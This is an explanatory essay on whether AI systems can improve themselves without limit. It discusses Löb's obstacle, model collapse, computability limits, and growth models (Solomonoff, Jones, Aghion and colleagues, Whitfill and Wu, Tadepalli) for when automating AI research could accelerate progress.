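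The agent can't prove the middle step. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only if T can prove X itself. If T could prove this for every X, it could prove every statement, including the false ones. The agent therefore can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They wanted agents that would approve successors of the same design, generation after generation, the way one tile repeats across a floor.

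The obstacle appears to affect Schmidhuber's machine too. He says that a proof of one rewrite covers all later rewrites, because expected utility includes their effects. The proof must indeed account for those effects, but this makes it harder to find. He suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. Yet the main benefit of a faster searcher is that the machine acts on later proofs sooner. To show that this is a benefit, the machine needs a reason to expect those proofs to be correct, and Löb's theorem rules out the most general reason it could give.

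There are several ways round the obstacle, and each has a cost:

- **Use a weaker system for each successor.** Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic, T1 be T0 plus the axiom that everything T0 proves is true, and so on upwards. An agent that uses T10 can approve a successor that uses T9. After ten approvals the line reaches T0 and stops. The successors may be faster or better informed, but each has a weaker logic.
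- **Approve only proofs up to a fixed length.** A formal system can certify its own proofs up to a given length, and a machine with a finite life needs no more than that. The straightforward method is to check all of them, which means doing the successor's reasoning in advance.
- **Replace certainty with probability.** Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) that a system of probabilities can describe itself almost exactly, but they gave no way to compute one. The method in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) is computable and comes to rely on its own future estimates, but it is far too slow to use.

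Löb's theorem limits self-improvement that comes with a proof of safety, so it doesn't limit an AI company that tests a new model and decides that the results are good enough, though the company may be wrong about the model.

### Training on one's own output

According to Chen and colleagues, the computer scientist Hector Zenil argued that a language model that trains on its own output can't improve without limit unless it gets a lasting supply of outside signal or builds symbolic models such as programs and equations. They call this an impossibility result and cite it under an earlier title. The current version, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026), makes a narrower claim and corrects two earlier statements as too strong.

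The part that holds up is simple. Suppose a model with output probabilities Q writes a large amount of text, and developers train a successor, with probabilities R, to predict that text. The successor's average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The first term is the unpredictability of the text itself, which training can't change. The second measures how far R differs from Q, and its minimum is zero, reached when R equals Q. The best possible successor by this measure is therefore an exact copy, so imitation alone does not steer it toward improvement.

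In practice, a model trained on the previous model's output is slightly worse than that model, because it learns from a limited sample and rare outputs can be missing by chance. In the simplest mathematical version, the frequencies in each sample become the next generation's probabilities, and a sample of size N removes on average 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 1,000 samples per generation, half the diversity is gone after about 690 generations. Researchers call this kind of decay model collapse. Real training is more complicated, and keeping the old data or correcting the new data can prevent the decay.

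One correction concerns how much outside data a loop needs to avoid this. The earlier version required the outside share to stay above a fixed minimum, which is unnecessary. Suppose each new model is a blend of the previous model and the true distribution. The error then falls towards zero if the outside shares add up to an unlimited total, and otherwise some of it remains. Shares of a half, a third, a quarter and so on have an unlimited total, so although the share itself falls towards zero, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, their total is limited and the error never falls below half its original size.

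The argument about imitation rests on three assumptions:

- The successor's only aim is to match its predecessor's output.
- No test, experiment or person selects the better outputs.
- No new data comes in from outside.

AI research meets none of them. When researchers train a model with a new design and measure how well it predicts text that neither they nor the model wrote, the result doesn't depend on the model's own estimate of what is good. Zenil and colleagues accept this kind of exception. A chess program can generate all its own games because the rules determine who won, a proof checker can reject a model's mistakes in mathematics, and a clock can measure whether new code runs faster. In all three cases, the share of human-written data can fall to zero and the system's output is still checked by something outside it.

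They are concerned about what happens when the system also has to improve the test. If one family of models proposes the changes, sets the targets and judges the results, a rising score may show only that the models' output meets their own standards. This is a serious problem for parts of AI research that have no objective test, such as choosing which question to study, but much less so for making training cheaper, which can be measured fairly directly.

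The other correction is that Zenil and colleagues now say methods that favour short programs as explanations can't get round the data-processing inequality. By this theorem, no amount of processing can add information about the outside world that the data did not already contain. A system can still learn by thinking, though people sometimes take the theorem to rule this out. In an example based on one in the paper, a ball is in one of 1,024 boxes, so finding it takes 10 bits of information. A learner who has opened half the boxes has gained 5.5 bits on average, and one who has opened them all has gained 10, although the contents of the boxes never changed. More computation can keep extracting useful results from fixed data until none are left, and experiments add new data.

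Zenil and colleagues claim in their subtitle that self-improvement and the singularity "are not near without symbolic model synthesis". Symbolic model synthesis means building and testing explicit structures, such as programs or equations, and it still counts if a neural network does it. They say that developers of leading systems already use such methods, and name Fable and Astra as examples, though they still think these systems are limited. By their own account, then, the subtitle's condition of being "without symbolic model synthesis" no longer describes the leading systems.

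They also tested 26 versions of language models, with up to 35 billion parameters, against a standard based on Solomonoff induction, and none met it. Solomonoff induction is an ideal form of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones. The result is evidence about how those models predict strings of digits, but not about how far a larger system could get by running experiments.

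### What rewriting can't compute

Chen and colleagues also report a result by Chien-Ping Lu, again citing the paper by an earlier title. They summarize it as showing that internal self-modification keeps a system within its current "computational layer", so no amount of it produces the leap in ability assumed in stories of recursive self-improvement. The theorem is sound, but they overstate how restrictive it is.

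*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026; since rewritten) defines a layer as all the yes-or-no problems that some program could solve with unlimited time and memory, given a fixed source of answers to consult. It proves that a program can't leave its layer by rewriting itself, even if it also rewrites the part that does the rewriting. This is because a single fixed program can simulate the entire process, treating the changing code as data, and so can solve any problem the process can solve.

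Turing proved that no computer can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. This problem is therefore outside the layer of ordinary computers, so no self-improving computer can solve it either. But a home computer from the 1980s, given unlimited memory and time, is in the same layer as the largest data centre, and so would be an AI system that did a century of research in a week. Lu states that staying within a layer sets no limit on the rate or extent of practical improvement.

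In this theory, Lu counts every outside answer, whether from a teacher, a document or an experiment, as an extra resource. Lu also proves that if two situations look identical in all the data an agent has but require different answers, no rule can get both right. To get both right, the agent needs an observation that comes out differently in the two situations. An AI researcher who can't tell from theory whether a new design will work is in this position, and a training run supplies the missing observation.

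Lu's experiments show that certainty can be hard to reach without advance knowledge of the problem. A program had to learn a hidden yes-or-no rule from a teacher's answers, and various methods decided when to release it to work without the teacher. In the hardest setting, where some informative cases were very rare, one method waited until the answers settled every possible case. It released the program in only 5% of 600 trials before the training examples ran out. Another method, which released the program once it passed a test on fresh examples, did so in 91% of trials. The error rate never exceeded the 2% target, though the testing used about twenty times as many labelled examples overall. A third method, which had advance knowledge of the problem's structure, reached certainty every time with an average of 12 examples. But Lu also proves that no general procedure can extract such knowledge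 from arbitrary code, which is an obstacle to generating a Gödel machine's axioms automatically.

He also let a program revise its own method of choosing questions. When the common cases changed, the revised method covered about 50% of cases on average while it was still learning, compared with 9% for a fixed method. A simple standard rule did better, covering 53% while examining far fewer examples. The tasks were tiny and artificial, so the result is weak evidence about large AI systems.

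### Does a system need to understand itself?

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann noticed that machines usually build things simpler than themselves, while living organisms can produce descendants more complex than they are. He suggested that there is a critical level of complexity above which machines can produce offspring at least as complex as themselves, and below which each generation is simpler than the last. He concluded that a machine that reproduces itself needs a working body and a description of that body.

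Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose a similar threshold for self-improvement. They argue that a system can sustain complete and autonomous self-improvement only if it can simulate its own operation and use the simulation to choose changes. They construct a self-simulating program using a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can obtain and use its own source code. They claim to prove that this program is equivalent, in a certain sense, to a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's optimality guarantee would then apply to it, with the same gaps. They also claim to prove that no procedure can decide in every case whether a change is an improvement.

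Zhang and colleagues call introspection only a "candidate necessary condition", and they say that Kleene's theorem alone doesn't show that current language models fall short of it. They base that conclusion instead on their review of experiments, in which they found only partial self-knowledge. They also have no scale for measuring a model's complexity, so nobody can yet say how far away the threshold is.

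The argument assumes that the system being improved must itself contain an adequate description of what it is changing. But developers build better models even though nobody can work out most of what a model has learned by reading its billions of numbers, and evolution produced the human brain without any description of how brains work. An AI agent inside a company could open the training code, run experiments with it and compare the results, just as its human colleagues do. Self-knowledge might help it choose better experiments, but the paper doesn't show that it needs complete self-knowledge. The argument also claims that no procedure can always recognise an improvement, but researchers only need one that is right often enough to justify the experiments.

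### How much outside signal is enough?

In a position paper described by Chen and colleagues, Tom Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system can master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches the real goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. These conditions are reasonable, but they don't specify how much experience or capacity is enough. Chen and colleagues describe the smallest amount of outside signal needed to sustain improvement as an open problem.

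They also point out that none of the limiting results in their survey rules out large effects from limited self-improvement under human direction, or faster progress with less human direction as long as experiments keep supplying results from outside the model. The theorems therefore neither prove rapid improvement nor exclude it. A Gödel machine can satisfy its optimality theorem without ever rewriting itself, and AI research could become a thousand times faster without violating anything that Löb, Zenil or Lu proved. The speed of improvement depends on how much each round of research adds to the next, a quantity that appears in none of these theorems.

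## When does a model of AI research predict runaway growth?

Those theorems leave out how much each round of research adds to the next. In growth models, researchers make an assumption about this quantity and calculate what follows. Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) contains one of the earliest such calculations for AI.

Ord retells it in its simplest form. Suppose computers double in speed in two years, and the research behind this is done by AI systems running on those computers. After the doubling, the AI systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. As with Chalmers's machines that each run twice as fast as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, by which time computers have passed every finite speed.

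Solomonoff's own version also counted the money. He assumed that human computer scientists halve the cost of computing every four years, and that an equally large community of AI researchers working alongside them would cut this to two years. He used two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and x is computing power per dollar. Both start at 1. The number 0.173 makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. R is yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units where R = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community for a year at starting prices.

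For any spending above zero, c reaches infinity at a finite date. Solomonoff gives 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. He guessed that a machine with the computing power of a brain would cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would cost 100 billion dollars that year and 100 million dollars forty years later. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on gives R = 0.1, and so a wait of about 11 years. He conceded that infinity was "a bit high" but thought it very likely that the research community would grow a hundredfold in that time.

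The calculation needs several assumptions:

- AI systems do the research as well as people do.
- Twice as much research effort makes progress twice as fast.
- Each doubling of computing power takes the same amount of research as the last.
- Better machines reach the AI researchers without delay.
- Computing power doesn't hit a physical limit first.

Solomonoff admitted that he was taking the last of these on faith. The cost of computing had kept falling only because engineers moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he assumed that other new technologies would follow. The assumption of constant difficulty is at least as doubtful, because Moore's law has needed ever more labour and capital, as Ord points out. If each doubling took twice as much research as the one before, researchers whose speed also doubled each time would still need two years per doubling, so growth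 would be exponential rather than explosive.

### From Jones's equation to a threshold

The modern version gives the growing difficulty of research its own term. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it grows, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The other two letters stand for the two things that hold research back.

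λ, which is at most 1, allows for people duplicating each other's work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. β, which is above 0, measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A halves each time A quadruples.

With a constant number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing in percentage terms. Jones's explanation for steady progress was that the population, and with it the number of researchers, had grown exponentially. If research labour grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of A settles at

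(λ/β) × n

The returns ratio, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If effort grows by 10% a year and r is 1.2, efficiency grows by about 12% a year.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the labour supply is C × A. The rest is substitution:

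1. Jones's equation: dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)
2. AI supplies all the labour: L = C × A
3. Put the second line into the first: dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β)
4. Collect the powers of A: dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Since C doesn't change, δ × C^λ is a constant, and the last line has the form k × A^p with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is hyperbolic if p is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. A 1% gain in efficiency brings 1% more labour, which speeds up research by λ%, while the growing difficulty of new ideas reduces the percentage return on research by β%. Progress accelerates if the speedup is larger than the reduction.

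Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His r and the returns ratio both equal 1 at the threshold, but elsewhere they differ unless β is 1. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the returns ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1.

The four-year calculation is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. The exponent is then 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. In an afterthought to his paper, Solomonoff argued in effect for a λ above 1. He reasoned that scientists can share their thoughts only through speech and writing, while the parts of one large machine can share everything, so a machine n times as large should be much more than n times as productive. This is a reason to doubt that the λ of human research teams applies to AI, but it isn't a measurement of λ.

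### Accelerating does not have to mean fast

In this model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take when β is 0.5, for different values of λ and of the first doubling time.

| λ | r | Ten doublings if the first takes 12 months | If the first takes 3 months | If the first takes 1 month |
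|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 167 months | 42 months | 14 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 120 months | 30 months | 10 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 90 months | 22 months | 7.5 months |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 40 months | 10 months | 3.3 months |

In the row for r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, progress accelerates and the formula reaches infinity after about 15 years. The first thousandfold improvement takes seven and a half of those years, and the tenth doubling still takes more than six months. With r = 0.8 and a first doubling of one month, progress slows throughout, but the same thousandfold improvement takes only 14 months, so people would have much less time to react than in the accelerating case.

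The first doubling time depends on how much labour AI supplies when it takes over the research. Suppose efficiency has been doubling every 12 months and AI then provides ten times as much labour as the human staff did. If λ is 0.6, research becomes about four times as fast and the next doubling takes three months. Cutting it to one month would take about 63 times the human staff's labour. This speed-up comes from the size of the new workforce and happens whether the returns ratio r is above or below 1, because r determines only what happens afterwards.

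### If AI does only part of the research

The derivation assumes that AI does all the work. The simplest way to relax this assumption is to add human labour, H, alongside AI systems that can do every task people can, which gives L = H + C × A. Ord notes that Davidson and Houlden built such a model in 2025, in which AI's share of the labour rises as AI becomes more efficient.

In the mixed case, a 1% gain in efficiency raises total labour by less than 1%, because the human part doesn't grow. If the human staff and the chips stay constant, progress starts to accelerate only when AI supplies more than 1/r of the labour. This threshold is 83% if r is 1.2, 50% if r is 2 and 33% if r is 3. If r is just above 1, progress therefore doesn't accelerate until people contribute very little of the labour.

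This calculation treats a human hour and an AI hour as interchangeable. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, instead divides research into tasks, only some of which machines can do. The result then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another.

If the elasticity is below 1, scarce human work on the tasks that people still do eventually limits the pace of research, however cheap the automated tasks become. An explosion therefore requires automating every task. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Growth is then permanently faster than it would otherwise be, but still exponential.

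If the elasticity is exactly 1, partial automation can be enough. In their example, machines help to produce both goods and ideas, and part of the output pays for more machines. Rewritten with β for the difficulty of finding ideas, growth explodes if

(e × b) / ((1 − a) × β) > 1

where a is the automated share of tasks in producing goods, b is the automated share in research, and e is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1%. If a, b and β are all one half, e only has to exceed one half. But if β is 2, e is 1 and a is one half, b would have to exceed 100%. No amount of research automation would then be enough without more automation elsewhere.

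If the elasticity is above 1, human researchers aren't necessary, and growth in the model explodes under fairly general conditions even if nobody automates anything further. Aghion and colleagues see this as a reason to treat an elasticity below 1 as the natural case. That is sensible for research as people have done it so far, since adding equipment has never made scientists dispensable.

Tadepalli shows that even with an elasticity below 1, an explosion doesn't need full automation at any particular date. In Aghion and colleagues' steady case, the pace of automation is constant. Tadepalli lets it depend on AI technology, so that faster progress also automates the remaining tasks faster. The human share of tasks never reaches zero, but it can shrink quickly enough to stop holding research back. Two conditions must then hold together:

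- **Efficiency:** λ × η > β
- **Capability:** λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. A 1% improvement in the general level of AI technology raises the research done per chip by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. With η = 1, the efficiency condition is again λ > β. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.5 and σ is 0.5, the capability condition requires μ above about 0.42, so each doubling of the level of AI technology must remove at least a quarter of the remaining human-only tasks.

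Both conditions must hold. If AI becomes cheaper to run without learning new tasks, the tasks left to humans become the bottleneck. If it learns new tasks without becoming cheaper to run, developers have to spread the same chips over more work. This is a stricter test than the derivation from Jones's equation, which assumes that the capability condition holds.

### Feedback through money and chips

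AI could also speed up its own development by making the economy richer, which would pay for more machines. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion that might result. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output reaches infinity in finite time.

If goods production is fully automated and technology keeps improving at a steady rate, the result is Type I. Machines make goods, including more machines, and better technology keeps raising the return on each machine. If research is fully automated, the result is Type II when β is below 1. The equation for ideas is then dA/dt = K × A^(1−β), where K is the stock of machines. New ideas raise output, and some of that output is invested in more machines, so K grows along with A. When λ is 1, the condition β < 1 is the same as r > 1 in the fixed-chips model,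 although the extra researchers come from investment here and from better software there.

These models commonly assume that people can build or buy more of every important input. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that this can lead to explosive growth because standard research-based growth models have increasing returns, meaning that doubling the workforce, the machines and the stock of ideas more than doubles output. Human labour normally prevents an explosion because an economy can't turn its output into more workers. AI that can substitute for those workers removes that obstacle. The review considers this argument relatively strong because the result follows from a wide range of standard models. However, those models share much of their structure, so their agreement is weaker support than the same number of independent findings would be.

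*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines several feedback loops in one model. Research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output finances further research. In this model, the two kinds of feedback reinforce each other and can together offset diminishing returns to ideas.

Two feedback loops can produce accelerating growth together even if growth would fade with either one alone. Suppose AI researchers improve both software and chips, and the returns ratio is 0.6 for each. If research effort grows by 10% a year, software efficiency and chip performance each grow by about 6%. The amount of AI labour depends on their product, which grows by about 12%. This exceeds the 10% growth in effort, so research effort grows faster the next year. With only one loop, 10% more effort would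 yield 6% more labour, and growth would fade. This example assumes that new chip designs replace existing chips immediately, so it overstates how fast the combined loop would run.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* that software feedback alone has about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration. The estimate is about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for producing more chips alone. These are judgements based on qualitative arguments, not calculations. The estimate is lowest for software, which can improve fastest because developers don't have to wait for factories, and highest for chip production, which is slowest.

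### What the derivation proves

The threshold follows algebraically from Jones's equation. If research follows the equation, AI supplies all the labour, the chips stay fixed, and λ remains greater than β, algorithmic efficiency will grow at an accelerating rate. The equation's use of powers is also an assumption. Ord considers a different formula, in which each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of researchers. The growth rate then rises forever but efficiency never reaches infinity, so self-improvement does not in general imply infinite efficiency at a finite date.

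The conclusion is also about efficiency rather than intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because the model describes more and more researchers of the same quality. He sees it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. Tadepalli objects that Jones's equation adds all research labour into one total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is false, more copies can't make up for a missing ability, and the model gives a lower bound only once AI can do every part of the research.

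Turning the conditional into a prediction requires a value for r. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate it by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort, measured by the number of human researchers. They conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster, which in their model implies a software intelligence explosion and perhaps dramatically better systems within months of full automation. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, describes comparing these growth rates as the conventional way to tell whether the loop leads to runaway growth.

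If Jones's equation holds and research labour has grown steadily, the growth rate of A is r × n, so the comparison gives r. But this value of r comes from a period in which people did the research and companies kept adding chips. Applying it to a period in which AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips also requires assuming that λ and β stay the same when AI replaces human researchers.

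## Which assumptions does that prediction depend on?

Even if r is above 1, progress may not run away. The derivation from Jones's equation assumes that each gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately, that research needs only labour, that AI can do all of that labour, and that efficiency has no ceiling. Dropping some of these assumptions only removes the prediction that efficiency becomes infinite, while dropping others stops the acceleration.

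### How long each round takes

When a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker, the noise builds up in steps because the sound takes time to travel back. In Ord's example, the two are 30 metres apart and each step lasts about a tenth of a second, so a smooth curve describes the process well enough. In AI research, a step can take months or years.

Ord therefore replaces the smooth equation with separate rounds. Round n adds an amount ΔAₙ to capability A and takes a time Tₙ, the generation time. He proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

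- the generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … have an infinite sum.

If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and capability passes every level before that date. If the generation times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are.

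Ord uses two extreme cases to show that doing well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. In the first, each round multiplies A by 2^A, but round n takes 1/n of a year. Starting from 1, capability reaches a 620-digit number after about two years, yet it stays finite at every date because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to capability. These generation times have a finite sum, and capability reaches infinity after about 101 years. But after 50 years it has risen by only about 69 points, so the first system would be far more worrying to live alongside, even though its capability never becomes infinite.

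If every round takes the same time, capability cannot become infinite at a finite date, whatever the rule for the gains. In the smooth model, adding A² per unit of time produces a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Adding A² per round instead roughly doubles the number of digits in A each round, so capability grows much faster than exponentially but is always finite. Capability also stays finite in a continuous model with a fixed delay between a gain and its effect on research.

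Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Inventing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and designing better training for the next model takes months. An agent can edit its own harness in seconds, but it will probably run out of useful edits soon if the underlying model stays the same. He concludes that the normal case is growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time.

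If each round keeps improving capability by the same percentage, an explosion might go through these phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at today's pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate climbs. Growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Improvements run out and capability levels off.

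The size of that minimum strongly affects how fast capability grows. With a 10% gain per round, capability doubles about every seven years if a round takes a year, and about every seven months if it takes a month. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. A falling doubling time doesn't show that rounds are getting shorter, because it can also result from bigger gains per round.

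### Why past returns cannot settle it

In the smooth model, the time that capability takes to climb from its present level A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

where f(A) is the speed of progress at capability A. The integral covers every level, including all those that no system has reached.

Suppose researchers have measured the speed of progress, f(A), at every capability level A up to 100 and found that it equals A². If that rule continues, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. If f(A) equals 100 × A above that level, capability stays finite at every date, even though both rules give the same speed at 100. It is equally possible that speed rises only with the square root of A up to 100 and with the square of A afterwards, in which case capability would still reach infinity at a finite date despite the disappointing early returns.

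A measured r above 1 therefore applies only to the range measured. Extending it further requires a reason to think the formula stays the same. Ord would also look at whether the returns are rising or falling and how much further the generation time can drop. Close to the threshold, even these checks may not help, because small differences in the returns change the outcome completely and measurements of AI capability are rough.

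### The choice of measure

The shape of a growth curve depends on the scale, as with chess ratings, but whether the curve reaches infinity depends less on the scale. If A grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm, so either one works for finding an infinity.

In other pairs of measures, one goes to infinity while the other stays finite. As a system approaches perfect reliability, the average time it runs between failures, which engineers often record, goes to infinity, but its success rate only approaches 100%. METR's time horizon behaves in a similar way. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task that METR tests, and Ord points out that such a system could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

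Even unlimited algorithmic efficiency might leave a system poor at work that nobody knows how to grade automatically. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which affects the economy. The feedback loop needs only narrow capability, so algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while AI's usefulness elsewhere rises slowly, if each gain in efficiency adds less to broad capability than the last. They admit that the division is too clean, since a system that excels at optimising algorithms would probably also excel at much of mathematics and programming.

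### Can more thinking replace experiments?

In a software intelligence explosion, the supply of chips for experiments doesn't grow. Whether this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments. A common formula for combining the two is

research effort = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where E is computation for experiments, L is labour and σ is the elasticity. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of E × L. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and AI then multiplies the labour while E stays at 1. Research effort rises from 1 to:

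| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers don't quite double the research effort. With 0.9 there is still a ceiling, but research could speed up enormously before reaching it. An elasticity below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration from labour alone, but it has to be low to rule out a large speed-up.

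Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into a version of Jones's equation with a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the threshold is still λ > β. If σ is exactly 1 and the inputs have equal weight, only half of λ counts, so the returns ratio has to exceed 2 instead of 1. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause explosive growth without AI.

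They estimated σ from how companies respond to prices, using 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use 20% more computation per employee when wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computation, then σ is 2. The estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour and computation can easily replace each other.

But a company with larger models may need larger experiments, because a method that works in a small model can fail in a big one. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a version that counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of the largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but zero is within the margin of error. A value of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

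The two versions give different explanations for why wages made up a shrinking share of research costs over the period. Computation was getting cheaper, so companies may have been replacing staff with it. But the cost of one large experiment was rising faster than wages, so companies may instead have been paying for experiments they couldn't do without.

The data aren't enough to tell which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, in which final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but it may not have. The assumption also keeps the number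 of large experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the equation in the second version, so that version's near-perfect fit is weak evidence for it.

The result that favours an explosion is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating the price of computation differently gives 0.89, which is below the threshold, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar.

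Each side also has an argument that doesn't depend on these estimates. People who expect substitution say that better researchers can design smaller experiments and choose more carefully which to run. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand tests instead of one. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, so AI would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests. Sceptics reply that ideas eventually need a test at scale. They can add that if raw computation were the right thing to count, including model size shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. Whitfill and Wu say, in favour of counting raw computation, that the data for it are relatively better.

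Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive, which seems right. More precise figures for the same years also might not give the elasticity that applies in a software explosion. Computation per employee rose in those years, but in a software explosion the number of AI researchers multiplies and computation per researcher falls. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials that could test that situation directly.

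### Two rates, and the slower one counts

Whitfill and Wu assume an AI that can fully replace a human researcher. Tadepalli instead lets AI take over research tasks gradually, but he leaves out the computation that experiments need. He therefore addresses a different question, whether AI labour can replace human labour.

At any moment, the tasks that only people can do limit research capacity. If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, even unlimited AI labour raises capacity to at most four times that of the human staff when AI can do half the tasks, and a hundred times when it can do nine-tenths. At an elasticity of zero, AI that can do nine-tenths of the tasks could raise capacity at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's bottleneck argument. Effective compute, the amount of AI research labour that the chips supply, also limits capacity. If the chips supply nine times as much labour as the human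 staff, total capacity can't exceed ten times the staff's, however many tasks AI can do.

The capability and efficiency conditions in the previous section come from these limits. In the long run, the limit that rises more slowly determines the rate of progress. Tadepalli expresses each limit as a return, which is the number of times the limit doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Both returns have to be above 1. The efficiency return is the returns ratio r applied to the cost of running AI, and the capability return measures how quickly the share of human-only tasks shrinks.

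| | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | 1.07 (the lower of the two) | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so Tadepalli thinks the likely obstacle is the cost of running AI, not its range of skills. He derives a policy from this, which is to cap the efficiency return at 1. In his model, the cap would rule out an explosion however quickly AI learned new tasks, and it would require lowering the return by only about 6% from the baseline estimate.

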